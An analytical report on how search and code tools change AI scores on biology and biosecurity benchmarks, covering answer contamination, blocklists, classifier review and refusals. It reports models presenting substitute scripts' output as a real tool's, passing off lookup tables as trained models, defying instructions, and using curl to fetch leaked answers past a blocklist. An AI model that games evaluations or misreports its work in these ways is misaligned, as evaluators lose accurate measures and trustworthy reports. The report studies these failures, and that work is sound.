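Allowing the original can be defended because someone whose experiment has failed would do well to check their instructions against a reliable version, and a model that finds that version is helping. But the shortcut works only because a question-writer changed a line in a published page. Many real experiments fail for reasons that comparing texts would not reveal, such as a degraded reagent. As Ho and Berg object, a user could also read the correct protocol without a model, so the uplift is small. For a test that is supposed to measure troubleshooting, the arguments for blocking the originals seem stronger, though the resulting score leaves out some help that the product gives.

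An agent restricted to curated sources can still find leaked answers. Wang and colleagues tested another agent, Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical literature database PubMed. It found no leaked answers on a set of 100 medical exam questions, but it found them 78% of the time on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts and so have their answers in the literature.

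A tester also can't identify contamination just by checking whether the model was looking for a solution. OpenAI's deep research card describes this problem in capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the model must recover a hidden string called a flag. Models sometimes came across part of a solution without looking for one. In other cases they searched for the solution but found only a write-up of a different puzzle, which OpenAI does not count as contamination. A tester therefore has to judge what each page contributed to the answer.

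### Keeping the answers out

Unpublished questions are the most direct remedy, though they may not stay unpublished. Han and colleagues warn that sharing an agent's search logs can leak the questions in them. The material behind an unpublished question may also be online. Scientists writing for TroubleshootingBench could adapt a published protocol as long as they changed several steps. A model that found the original protocol would see several differences, only one of which was the planted error, so comparing the two versions would help it much less than on ProtocolQA. Unpublished question sets also favour knowledge that is hard to find anywhere, so they can miss real help that browsing gives on more ordinary problems.

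OpenAI (2025) describes a combination of defences for tests that are already public in the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. A blocklist removes search results from listed sites. A classifier then checks the browsing runs for cheating, and people read every run it flags.

A blocklist misses copies on sites it doesn't list. The same protocol may be on protocols.io, in a paper's methods section and in a supplier's manual. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered scores far less than turning search off, and concluded that much of the useful evidence, and possibly much of the leakage, was on other sites. A blocklist that covers only the browser can also miss other tools that reach the web. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GPT-5 using curl, a command-line program for fetching web pages, to get a flag (the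 answer to a hacking challenge) from an online write-up.

The same blocklist removes too much. Blocking protocols.io removes the protocols that the test questions were based on, but also every other protocol on the site, including ones a careful scientist would consult. The product does not block the site for ordinary users.

Testers can filter more precisely when answers are distinctive. For their hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues had o3 search several times for sites with solutions or source code, and blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page that contained the flag or the challenge's name, except for a few names that were too generic. They saw no cheating afterwards. Biology answers have no equivalent of a flag, since "70% ethanol" appears on a huge number of unrelated pages. A filter could instead block pages that share long passages with the question. That would block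 word-for-word copies of the original protocol on any site and leave the rest of protocols.io open, although a paraphrase would get through.

Classifiers miss real cases and raise false alarms, and testers rarely publish how often. Wang and colleagues published error figures for the AI judge they used to detect leaked answers. On one medical test, everything the judge flagged was a real leak, but it missed about one in six of the leaks that human annotators found. On a larger test, people checked only the cases the judge had flagged. About 5% of those were false alarms, but the number of leaks it missed is unknown.

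OpenAI's manual review has the same gap. Reading every flagged run corrects the classifier's false positives, but it can't find the cheating runs that were never flagged. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would give an estimate of how many were missed, but reading all of them is seldom practical. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes using AI reviewers for this reason, with a rubric of known cheating risks for each benchmark. Such a rubric will be weakest on cheating methods that nobody has seen yet.

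Wang and colleagues would go further and have every agent search the same closed collection of documents. This would also stop changes to the live web from making a benchmark easier or harder from one month to the next, a problem Chen (2026) raises. Whoever assembled such a collection for ProtocolQA would still have to decide whether to include the original protocols.

### Dropping the contaminated runs

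The fullest public example of filtering comes from the hacking tests in OpenAI's deep research system card. OpenAI removed the runs in which the model had found hints or solutions online, then recalculated the success rate for a single attempt. It used single attempts because some challenges no longer had the 12 valid runs that its usual measure needs. The rate fell from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional-level challenges, from 56.8% to 39% on college-level ones, and from 62.9% to 59.1% on high-school ones. These filtered scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing, and OpenAI concluded that the gain from browsing was mainly contamination.

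Removing runs can bias a score, however, because the removed runs are not a random sample. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a puzzle and would solve it 40 times with no leaked solution available. In 30 attempts, it finds a write-up of the solution and succeeds.

- If those 30 are a random selection, the other 70 include 28 successes, and the filtered score is the correct 40%.
- If the model looks for a write-up only when it is stuck, all 30 would otherwise have been failures. The other 70 then include all 40 real successes, and the filtered score is 57%.
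- If the model finds write-ups while checking work that is already right, the 30 would have succeeded anyway. Only 10 real successes are left among the 70, and the filtered score is 14%.

A tester usually can't tell which of these cases applies, so it is safer to report two scores, one counting every flagged run as a failure and the other counting every flagged run as a success. In all three cases, the true score of 40% lies between them or equals one of them, provided the classifier caught every contaminated run. The range can be wide (28% to 58% in the first case), but the filtering can't justify a narrower one. Repeating the test with the pages that contain the answers blocked is better still, if the tester has the resources.

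On the held-out virology set, by contrast, OpenAI attributed the gain from browsing to useful information rather than leaked answers. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the questions being secret, and OpenAI has not published the searches that would confirm it. By the time of gpt-oss, OpenAI was also using its blocklist, classifier and manual review on the virology set, presumably as a precaution.

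The hacking result is a poor guide to how much contamination to expect in biology, because people routinely publish their solutions to hacking challenges but hardly ever publish an explanation of a stranger's failed experiment.

### Models that look for the test

A model might also recognise a benchmark and search for its answers. There is little evidence on this, and very little of it concerns biology. Wang and colleagues treat search results that point to benchmark-related pages as a sign that the agent is looking for the benchmark, and they found at least one such result for 72 of the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But their method matches web addresses and counts general data-hosting sites such as GitHub. It shows what the search engine returned, which is weak evidence of what the agent was looking for. Han and colleagues left open whether agents know that they are being tested.

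Models searching online for answers is better documented in hacking tests than in biology tests. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen models search the internet for solutions. This was rare in CAISI's earlier tests on 40 hacking tasks, where reviewers found three cases from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from nine other models.

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) confirmed that contamination occurs when an existing hacking agent gets web search, and proposed testing agents in live competitions instead. A model that recognises a live competition gains little, because nobody has written up the solutions yet. The closest equivalent in biology is to have models predict the results of unpublished experiments, as some of OpenAI's newest tests do.

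### How o3 passed the median expert, then didn't

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, reports that helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43% on open-ended ProtocolQA, against a median of 42% for 19 scientists with doctorates. Every other configuration of o3 and o4-mini scored below that median.

Three months later, in the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI plotted o3's result again and noted that it was now lower "as a result of further decontamination efforts". The new figure appears only in a chart, but it must be below the median expert's score of 42%, because OpenAI says every model shown there was. The card doesn't explain the decontamination efforts. The gpt-oss card mentions that OpenAI re-ran o3 on ProtocolQA with a blocklist after outside experts reviewed its methods, so the July correction was probably similar.

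The April evidence was too weak to show that o3 had passed, even before the correction changed its narrow pass to a fail. If browsing had supplied just two of o3's correct answers, removing them would have put its score below the expert median. Even if browsing had supplied none, the 43% score would have had a standard error of about 4.8 points, and a median based on 19 people is also uncertain. The result was therefore consistent with o3 being somewhat better or somewhat worse than the median expert.

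A fair comparison also requires the same rules for the scientists and the model. If only the scientists could open protocols.io, the corrected score understates the model's ability relative to theirs.

It is also unclear which expert baseline a model should have to pass. OpenAI's cards call the higher baseline on this test, 54%, the "consensus" of the experts, while Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. These are different measures, because a group's pooled answers can score higher than almost all of its members. No model in these comparisons reached 54%, so the discrepancy didn't affect any result.

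OpenAI's risk decisions don't seem to have depended on the median expert's score either. In April it judged o3 below its High level for biology, even though o3 had apparently scored above the median expert. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High, although by then no model had scored above the median expert.

A blocklist that includes protocols.io also blocks legitimate reading, so the lower score does not prove that the missing points came from cheating. Separating the two effects would require testing o3 on the same questions under three conditions: without browsing, with only the original protocols and copies of the dataset blocked, and with open browsing. The difference between the first two scores would estimate how much ordinary reading helps, and the difference between the last two would estimate how much finding the answers adds.

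## Search and code execution on laboratory-knowledge tasks

The matched comparisons so far come mostly from OpenAI and mostly concern virology and protocols. LABBench2 covers a much wider range of laboratory work. Laurent and colleagues tested several frontier models on it, first without tools and then with them, mainly web search and code execution. LABBench2 separates skills that hazard benchmarks mix together, such as finding a published fact and diagnosing a faulty protocol, although, like LAB-Bench, it isn't a hazard test.

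Averaged over the whole benchmark, the gains are far larger than the one to seven points OpenAI reported in 2025.

| Model | Without tools | With search and code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% | +26.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% | +20.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% | +17.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56.4% | +16.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% | +14.6 points |

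These averages come from the online leaderboard for Laurent and colleagues' benchmark. Tools also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.2 was fourth of the five without tools and first with them, so a tester using only no-tool scores would have picked the wrong model as the best research assistant. The gap between the best and worst models also grew from 8 points to 14.

The gains in the last column may also reflect longer reasoning. The leaderboard labels only the runs with tools "high", which means high reasoning effort according to the notes on a later re-run of Laurent and colleagues' tests, so the models probably reasoned for longer when they had tools. Edison Scientific, which runs the leaderboard, lists average times for the protocol questions on its *ProtocolQA2* page. GPT-5.2 took 8 seconds without tools and 1.3 minutes with them. GPT-5.2 Pro already took 1.3 minutes without tools,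 and it gained less across the benchmark. Some of GPT-5.2's 26-point gain may therefore be due to extra reasoning.

A smaller problem is that the averages with tools cover 14 of the 15 task sets, while most of those without tools cover all 15. Depending on which set is missing, GPT-5.2's gain on the same 14 sets could be about 24 to 30 points.

Scores drop by 26 to 46 points between LAB-Bench and LABBench2 because the newer benchmark's questions are harder, not because of tools. A reader who compares an old no-tool score on LAB-Bench with a new with-tool score on LABBench2 could easily conclude, wrongly, that tools make models worse.

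### Finding a source and reading it

In its announcement, Edison Scientific describes the increase from tools as "dramatic (though variable)". The gains were especially clear on questions about papers, patents and clinical trials, which the writers aimed to make answerable from only one document. A model without search has to rely on what it remembers of that document.

The table shows the best score any model achieved on each kind of look-up task. The leaderboard summary doesn't specify the configuration, but presumably all of these runs used tools.

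| What the model has to find | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in a clinical trial record (TrialQA) | 120 | 93% |
| A fact in a patent (PatentQA) | 121 | 91% |
| A fact in a research paper (LitQA3) | 168 | 85% |
| A value in a paper's table (TableQA2) | 100 | 70% |
| An entry in a specialised database (DbQA2) | 86 | 45% |
| Something shown in a paper's figure (FigQA2) | 101 | 43% |
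| Something in a paper's supplementary files (SuppQA2) | 125 | 37% |

These questions test whether a model can look up the source, so doing that isn't cheating in the way that finding the source of a ProtocolQA question might be. SourceQuality, another LABBench2 family, is less clear-cut. Its 150 questions ask why an expert panel excluded a study from a systematic review. The best model scored 90%, but the reviews are open access and give the panel's reasons, so a model with search could find the answer instead of judging the study.

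The LABBench2 questions are now public as well, so models might find the answer key. There is no sign of this yet on LitQA3. When Generality Labs, which maintains its own version of the test code, re-ran GPT-5.2 with tools in June 2026, the model scored 80%, compared with 82% in Laurent and colleagues' run.

LABBench2's figure questions show the limits of search. Each question comes in three versions, in which the model receives the figure as an image, the whole paper as a PDF, or only the question. GPT-5.2 had the top score in all three, with 66% when given the image, 64% when given the paper and 43% when it had to find the paper.

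Having to pick the right figure out of a paper therefore barely lowered GPT-5.2's score, but having to find the paper lowered it by about 22 points. That drop is larger than its other results would suggest. On LitQA3, it found and understood the right paper 82% of the time. If it had found these papers equally reliably and read them as well as it read a supplied PDF, it would have scored about 52% (0.82 × 0.64), nine or ten points above its actual score. It may sometimes have found a paper's text but been unable to open the figure, although with 101 questions the gap could be partly chance.

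Tools made much less difference when the model already had the paper. On table questions with the PDF supplied, Edison Scientific's *TableQA2 (pdf)* page shows Gemini 3 Pro at 88% both with and without tools. GPT-5.2 Pro lost two points with tools and Opus 4.6 gained seven.

Supplementary files hold much of the detail that a paper leaves out, including full experimental methods. Search also raised scores on questions about these files, but those scores stayed far below the scores for a paper's main text. Laurent and colleagues suspect that the variety of file types is the cause, since a supplement may be a PDF, a spreadsheet or a folder of images. If they are right, better file handling would remove the obstacle without any improvement in the model's understanding of biology.

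The database questions draw on 43 data sources that biologists use. The model has to choose the right source, work out how its records are organised and distinguish entries with very similar names. Without tools, GPT-5.2 answered six of 86 questions correctly (7%). The best score on the leaderboard is Gemini 3 Pro's 45%. These scores come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of tools. Tools probably helped a great deal, but models using them still got more than half the questions wrong.

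Testers also learn little from running such questions without tools. The 7% means that GPT-5.2 unsurprisingly hasn't memorised the databases, but it isn't evidence about whether the model could use them.

### Why DNA sequences respond to code

Biologists often need to know a sequence's GC content, the share of its letters that are G or C, because it affects how tightly the two strands of DNA hold together. Take this made-up sequence of 20 letters:

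ATGGCGTACCTTGAGCGATC

It has six Gs and five Cs, so its GC content is 11/20, or 55%. Counting them is easy for a person but surprisingly awkward for a language model, which reads text in chunks of several characters called tokens. To count letters, it has to recall how each chunk is spelled and keep a running total. If it is off by one, the answer becomes 50% or 60%. In the programming language Python, with the sequence stored as s, the calculation is

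(s.count("G") + s.count("C")) / len(s)

and the same line works for a sequence of any length.

Small error rates add up over long sequences. A model that copies each letter correctly 99.9% of the time would copy a 20-letter sequence perfectly 98% of the time, but a 3,000-letter sequence only about 5% (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The cloning tasks in LABBench2, in which the model plans the assembly of a piece of DNA, often involve sequences at least that long, and a single wrong letter can spoil a design.

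With tools, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 did better on cloning tasks when they received the sequence as a file than when it was in the prompt. This may be because a program can read a file directly, whereas the model may have to retype a sequence from the prompt into its program and can make mistakes doing so.

SeqQA2, the LABBench2 family for sequence work, has 20 kinds of task with 20 questions each. When many answers could be right, a program checks the model's design, for example by simulating PCR with its primers. Tools especially improved scores on calculations such as GC content. Every model scored lowest on tasks that involve finding or changing a short stretch within a longer sequence, such as primer design.

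Tools narrowed the differences between models on sequence and cloning tasks, presumably because every model could do the counting in Python. But tools widened the differences across the whole benchmark, perhaps because models differ more in how well they search than in how well they write short programs.

Running code doesn't help if the model doesn't have the right sequence. In another version of the same tasks, the model has to fetch the sequence itself, and every model did very poorly even with tools. GPT-5.2 scored about 10% on this version without tools. The same database problem makes any single SeqQA2 score hard to interpret. One version of Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard puts Gemini 3 Pro first with 52.5%, and another puts Opus 4.6 first with 44.2%, from the same number of runs. Most likely, one version shows each model's best run and the other shows an average over several.

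The cloning scores are even less certain because there are only 14 tasks, each worth about seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 with tools solved four of them (29%) in both the original run and the June re-run. According to the notes on the re-run, the model declined about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds. It therefore solved about half of the tasks it attempted, so the 29% score may understate its ability.

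### Meta's tests with Python biology libraries

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model, a fairly small open-weight coding model, with three other open models on SeqQA, the original LAB-Bench sequence test. Meta ran the comparison before releasing the model, both with and without Python, which is a stronger tool than a program that counts letters.

The Python tool came with four free molecular biology libraries for tasks such as designing primers and simulating DNA assembly. A model that uses them still has to recognise which function the question requires and supply the right inputs.

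Even with the libraries, all four models scored below the human expert baseline on SeqQA. On LitQA2, a test of questions about the scientific literature, Meta gave the models a paper-search tool, which raised their scores dramatically. LitQA2 was the only LAB-Bench test in the report on which at least one model matched or beat the experts. But Meta had loaded the tool with every paper that the questions draw on, so the models were searching a small collection that was certain to contain the answer, which is much easier than searching the web.

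Meta warns that good tools can hide differences between models. This affects its own conclusion, because Meta judged the release safe partly because the model performed no better than open models already available. Models with the same good tools may score about the same even if their biology knowledge differs. A test without tools is better at detecting such differences.

A reasonable reply is that users can install the libraries too. If a weaker model with free software does a task as well as a stronger one, the stronger model adds little risk on that task. The no-tool comparison is more useful for predicting how the models will differ on tasks that have no library.

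### What code leaves undone

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that better shows which parts of the work remain difficult once a model has good software. Agents had to plan 65 realistic cloning projects using Python, a biology library and a primer-design program, but without web access. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 31%, and the other seven systems scored between 9% and 22%. The benchmark has no results without tools, but such a run would probably have scored close to zero because the pieces of DNA were up to 15,000 letters long.

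The agents usually edited the sequences correctly. One task asked for a set of DNA constructs to test how a cell reads past a stop signal in a gene. Of the 39 sets the agents submitted, 38 had the four main constructs exactly right, but none included the fifth, a control needed to rule out another explanation of the result. Several agents mentioned that explanation in their written answers but treated it as background that affected all the constructs equally.

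The available software could have caught other failures. Agents often designed two primers that were each suitable alone but would not work as a pair, for instance because they would stick to each other. A short program can test for this, but the agent has to realise that the test is needed. Sivakumar and colleagues comment that a molecular biologist would normally anticipate several of the mistakes they saw.

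Astra succeeded on 27% of its attempts at the 50 tasks that asked for a cloning protocol, but with ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of them. Someone would still have to tell the good plans from the bad ones, which a simulator did in this benchmark.

### Protocol questions with tools

ProtocolQA2 is the part of LABBench2 most like a hazard benchmark. Its 125 questions follow the pattern of the original ProtocolQA, but the protocols are longer, the questions are not multiple choice, and the model has to name a single error instead of listing several possibilities.

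| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.6% | 61.6% | +8.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 41.6% | +5.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.6% | 58.4% | +4.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 47.2% | 50.4% | +3.2 points |

The average gain is 5.4 points, about a quarter of what the same four models gained across the whole benchmark. It is closer to the gains in OpenAI's results from 2025 than to those on the rest of LABBench2.

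Opus 4.5 is missing from the table because its results conflict. In March 2026 it scored 33% without tools and 51% with them, but two January entries marked as retries show 48% without tools and 31% with them. Edison Scientific doesn't explain the retries. They seem to cover only some of the questions, since no whole number of correct answers out of 125 gives exactly 48.4% or 31.4%, and that is a good reason to ignore them. But the 33% is also suspiciously low for a model whose immediate successor scored 54%.

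The standard error on each difference in the table is about 4.4 points, by the rule of thumb for paired scores. None of the four gains is significant alone, although Gemini's comes close. All four are in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Their average is stronger evidence than any single gain, but not four times as strong, because the models all answered the same questions.

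Even if the gain on protocols is real, search may not have caused it. On questions about figures, GPT-5.2 improved even when it already had the image, from 56% without tools to 66% in what was presumably the run with tools. There was nothing to look up, so the improvement probably came from longer reasoning or from using code to enlarge parts of the image. Longer reasoning could equally explain the smaller gain on protocols. Some of the protocols are also public, so a model with search may have gained a few points by finding the original. Legitimate research probably added less than five points.

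*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compares published protocols with the versions that scientists adapted for their own experiments on Benchling, a platform for recording laboratory work, and turns the changes into 149 questions. The model receives the published protocol with each question, so finding it online doesn't help, and the scientists' changes are presumably not on the web.

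All nine models had internet search, and the benchmark didn't test them without it, so it can't show how much search changes scores. Even with search, Claude Opus 5 earned only 59% of the available marks, and the other models earned between 34% and 47%. When Sivakumar and colleagues counted only the best of ten attempts at each question, Opus 5 still missed about a quarter of the marks. Grok 4.5 processed the most input text per answer, probably because it searched so heavily, but scored at least 12 points below Opus 5. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so scores on routine protocol changes might be higher.

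The models were better at working out what experimental results implied than at answering questions that depended on tacit knowledge or on a sense of which explanation or approach an expert would consider most likely or best. Sivakumar and colleagues base this observation on an informal reading of the failures, but it is consistent with the cloning results, where agents with good software still left out a necessary control.

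### What this predicts for hazard benchmarks

Tools should help more when the model lacks a fact it can look up or a calculation it can run in code than when it lacks the judgement to see why an experiment failed. If so, no-tool scores greatly understate what a model can do with tools on tests of database look-up and sequence handling, such as those borrowed from LAB-Bench. They should understate it only slightly on the VCT and TroubleshootingBench, where most of the difficulty lies in diagnosis. World-Class Biology should show a larger effect than either, as SecureBio's small test of ChatGPT agent suggested.

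The prediction is least secure for databases and supplementary files. The facts in them are available, but the models tested in early 2026 often couldn't retrieve them. Newer models may well be better at opening awkward files and querying databases, in which case tool access will raise scores on those questions more than it did before. Scores could also rise on hazard questions whose answers are in a supplement, so a tester who measured a small effect of browsing in 2025 would need to measure it again.

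## Tasks that require code, and cases where tools lower the score

Most of the tests described so far let a model search or run code but also accept answers it works out unaided. Some newer tests require a working program or correct use of biology software, and give little or no credit to a model that knows the biology but can't get the program to run. On these tests, a model can score lower on the version with tools than on the version without them.

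*Same Biology, Different Scores* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces DISSECT, a benchmark that measures this effect directly. It has nine biosecurity tasks and includes two matched pairs, one on molecular biology and one on biosecurity reasoning. Both versions in a pair test the same science, but only one requires code. Some frontier models scored near the ceiling on the version without code and near the floor on the version with it. The ranking of models could also change between versions. A tool interface sometimes led a model to refuse a task that it would do without one. Having code could also make results worse on tasks that mainly need reasoning.

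Two pairs show that such a collapse can happen, but not how often, and *Same Biology, Different Scores* calls the evidence preliminary. Its abstract gives no scores or model names, so it is unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 would collapse in the same way.

Matching two versions of a task is also hard because one may be marked more strictly. Suppose one version requires an explanation of how to divide a gene into pieces that will rejoin, and the other requires a program that produces the pieces. The science is the same, but a sound explanation can earn full marks despite a small slip, while one wrong letter in the program's output may make the second answer wrong. Some of the drop in score between the two would come from stricter marking rather than difficulty with code.

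### Offering a tool and requiring one

A model can still answer directly when a tool is optional, but when the tool is required, it must use the tool correctly as well as know the answer. In the invented example below, four models face the same biology questions under three conditions. Code doesn't help with the science in these questions, so it can only hinder the models. In the last column, a model earns credit only if it knows the biology and its program works.

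| Model | Share of its programs that work | No code | Code offered | Code required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 90% | 18% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| C | 90% | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| D | 50% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

If knowledge and coding skill are independent, the score with code required is the no-code score multiplied by the share of programs that work. A and C both end up at 18%. A is strong in biology but few of its programs work (0.9 × 0.2), while C is weak in biology but most of its programs work (0.2 × 0.9). A tester who saw only the last column would conclude that A and C are equally weak in biology and that B is the strongest, although A is far stronger than B.

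When code is optional, a failed program doesn't lower A's score, because A can still answer from memory. C's 20% in the optional-code column is therefore much better evidence of missing knowledge than its 18% in the next column.

Model D shows how an optional tool can lower a score. It writes a program for half the questions and submits the output without checking it, even on questions it would have got right by reasoning. It scores 40% on that half and 80% on the other, for an average of 60%. A model can also waste time debugging, or refuse to answer because the tool is available. Something like D's behaviour could explain why code lowered scores on DISSECT's reasoning-heavy tasks, though that is a guess.

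Which column matters for risk depends on who is using the model. The 18% applies to someone who relies on the agent for everything, but it is a severe underestimate for someone who can program, because that person needs only A's knowledge.

### Benchmarks that exist only with tools

Most agentic biology benchmarks report only scores with tools. The three tasks in *ABC-Bench* are largely coding problems, so there would be very little to learn from a run without tools. Eight models each attempted every task ten times. Graders gave partial credit and left refused attempts out of the averages.

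| Task | Models' average scores | Human experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments for assembly | 70% to 100% | 33% |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 51% to 100% | 20% |
| Getting past DNA-order screening | 39% to 78% | 22% |

Only four models have a score on the screening task, because the other four refused all or nearly all of it. *ABC-Bench* attributes the lower scores on this task to weak creativity, since there is no published method to follow. That may be right, but a design also has to meet requirements much like those of the fragment task, so there are more ways to lose marks. A version that required the idea but no code would help separate the two explanations.

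The code requirement also affects the human scores. The experts were biologists with at least two years of Python experience, and they had up to five hours per task. Several still made coding errors, even though the graders fixed simple slips such as bad indentation before scoring. The experts also worked from an earlier set of instructions that differed from the models'. The models did outscore the experts on these tasks, but some of their lead comes from being better at programming than the biologists.

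A fault in the set-up can easily look like a gap in a model's knowledge. During development of the robot task, the agents kept looking for the manual of a commercial laboratory kit, which the human experts had been able to read online but the agents' web tool couldn't retrieve. The designers noticed and put a copy where the agents could open it. If they had looked only at final scores, they might have concluded that the agents didn't know the procedure.

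In the other episode, which took place in a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a robot to carry out a routine DNA assembly. A human assistant ran each script without changing it and passed any error message back to the model. The model fixed each error after seeing the message once, and all three assemblies worked. It had done worse in simulation, apparently because it didn't routinely check its work. It had a simulator to test its scripts but, *ABC-Bench* suggests, didn't always use it thoroughly. Three successes are a small sample, however, and the physical set-up differed from the simulated one.

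### Operating biology software

Specialised software brings further obstacles, such as installation, awkward file formats and data spread across several sources. In July 2025, SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to generate protein sequences with a biodesign tool. The agent could not install or run the tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. OpenAI notes in the agent's system card that o3 had also done this after similar failures.

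The agent got a perfect score on the DNA fragment task in nearly every run, so it was not generally bad at biological programming. A security setting may have contributed to the poor result. At launch, OpenAI restricted the agent's terminal to fetching images and certain datasets, which would make most software hard to install. The system card does not link this restriction to the result, and SecureBio may have tested under different restrictions.

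Seven outside experts who tried the agent for OpenAI saw a similar split. They rated it close to a specialist on questions about protocols and troubleshooting, but weaker on tasks it had to carry out, such as using design tools. OpenAI suggests that incomplete responses and technical glitches may explain the lower ratings.

A grader that compares a substituted script's output with a correct result would give it zero, which would look like ignorance of protein design. A grader that checks only for a plausible file of sequences might give it full marks. To avoid both mistakes, the tester has to check whether the software ran.

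Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) included such a check in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They tested seven models on two pieces of software, one that scores mutations in viral proteins and one that designs proteins, and added triggers to the design tool's code that recorded whether an agent had used it. The triggers mattered for Grok 4.3, which often concluded, contrary to its instructions, that its machine was too weak to run the tool. It then usually wrote Python code that altered protein sequences and called the result a "demonstration". Unlike ChatGPT agent, it disclosed the substitution, but it still had not done the task.

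Lee and colleagues also tested whether models knew which software to use. Many models scored around 80% on plain questions about what a tool does, either choosing from 53 options or naming the tool themselves. On questions that described a specific design goal, scores mostly fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals account for some of the fall, but models that answered nearly everything also scored lower. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much the added context lowered scores.

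The agents usually understood what the software was for and took a sensible approach to using it. They often failed because of a single mistake, such as overlooking gaps in a data file and so producing a protein of the wrong length. Small error rates add up over a long task, so an agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will complete all ten only about 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues think that a user who stayed involved and asked follow-up questions could prevent many of these failures, even without knowing the software.

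Missing biological knowledge was probably not the main obstacle, because adding biological detail to the prompt helped on only some tasks. It helped with a harmless fluorescent protein, partly because the most detailed prompts stated how long the new protein should be. It did not help consistently on the mutation-scoring task, and on a viral protein, results were worse with more detail. Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra information drew the agents' attention away from a data source they needed. Refusals by the strongest models make the viral protein result hard to interpret.

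None of these tests has a version without tools, and neither does *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2025), which tests whether agents can carry out a protein-design workflow using specialised biological AI models. Three of the six models in the original study refused every task. The other three were inconsistent at planning, navigating the software and applying biological information. Weaknesses in planning and biology would presumably also lower scores on a written test, whereas trouble with the software would not, but an overall score combines all three.

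### Refusals that look like inability

Refusals also lower the score. If model A in the invented table attempted only half of the tasks that require code, its 18% score would fall to 9%, even though its knowledge and programming ability hadn't changed.

On the DNA fragment task in *ABC-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of attempts and scored perfectly on the rest. Counting refusals as zero would lower its score to 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused half and averaged 70% on the rest, so its score would fall to 35%, about level with the human experts. Excluding refusals is also imperfect, because it assumes the model would have done equally well on the attempts it refused.

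Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a refusal. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model often declined a task and then did part of it. On one ABLE task, the average score was above zero even though every run contained a refusal, so leaving out refused runs would have left no data for that task.

The same GPT-5.5 version refused none of the questions on the VCT or MBCT, but it refused at least part of the screening task in 23% of attempts and had high refusal rates on most ABLE tasks. This fits DISSECT's finding that tools can trigger refusals, but it isn't strong support because the agentic tasks also have more openly dual-use goals than the question sets. Only a matched pair can separate the effect of the interface from that of the subject.

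It is unclear why an interface would matter. A model may treat carrying out a task as more serious than explaining it. Automated filters could also play a part, since an agent's run produces much more text that could trigger them. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, most refusals and filter blocks came as soon as the agent received the prompt, but some stopped it partway through. The researchers recorded these "denials" separately from other failures. Merging the two would have made Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 look like the least capable models on the viral-protein tasks, when they had mostly not attempted them.

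### How far 2026 models have improved

Some of the weaknesses seen in 2025 remain. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes lost marks on ABC-Bench through simple errors, such as submitting a Python script with the wrong indentation. By June, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results so far on every ABLE task it attempted, though it refused the highest-level planning steps.

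A harder test followed in October. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) required agents to rebuild published biological AI tools rather than just run them. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, training data, and either the tool's paper or only its abstract, but no internet access. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance on one measure as a percentage of the original's.

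On a tool that designs small molecules, all four agents averaged between 99% and 102%. On one that finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape, Claude Opus 5 averaged about 110% with the full paper, and the other three averaged between 77% and 92%. The agents could concentrate on the one measure that counted, so a score above 100% does not mean a better tool overall. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also found moderate evidence that the agents had remembered some of the public code. Even so, these agents did much more than what ChatGPT agent had failed to do a year earlier.

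Results were different for the most complex tool, which generates new protein structures. Kimi K3 scored zero on every attempt. Opus 5 averaged about 20%. Its best attempts scored around 60%, but those scores are doubtful because almost none of the structures contained a common structural element that the original tool routinely produces. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but in all six attempts it submitted a lookup table of known protein structures instead of training a model.

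Like ChatGPT agent, Sol replaced the required method with something easier, but Sol's substitute raised the score instead of lowering it. Averaged over the three tools and both amounts of information, Sol's score is about 96% if the lookup tables count and 62% if they count as zero. The main score would not have revealed the problem. Muthupandiyan and colleagues caught it by comparing the structures with known ones.

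Installing unfamiliar biology software, the step that stopped ChatGPT agent, has been studied less. Lee and colleagues gave their agents downloaded software and the necessary libraries, and the agents in *ReproBAIT* built their own tools in a prepared environment. Both studies show that newer agents can do a lot once the set-up is ready, but they provide little evidence on whether an agent can install such software by itself or would admit to failing.

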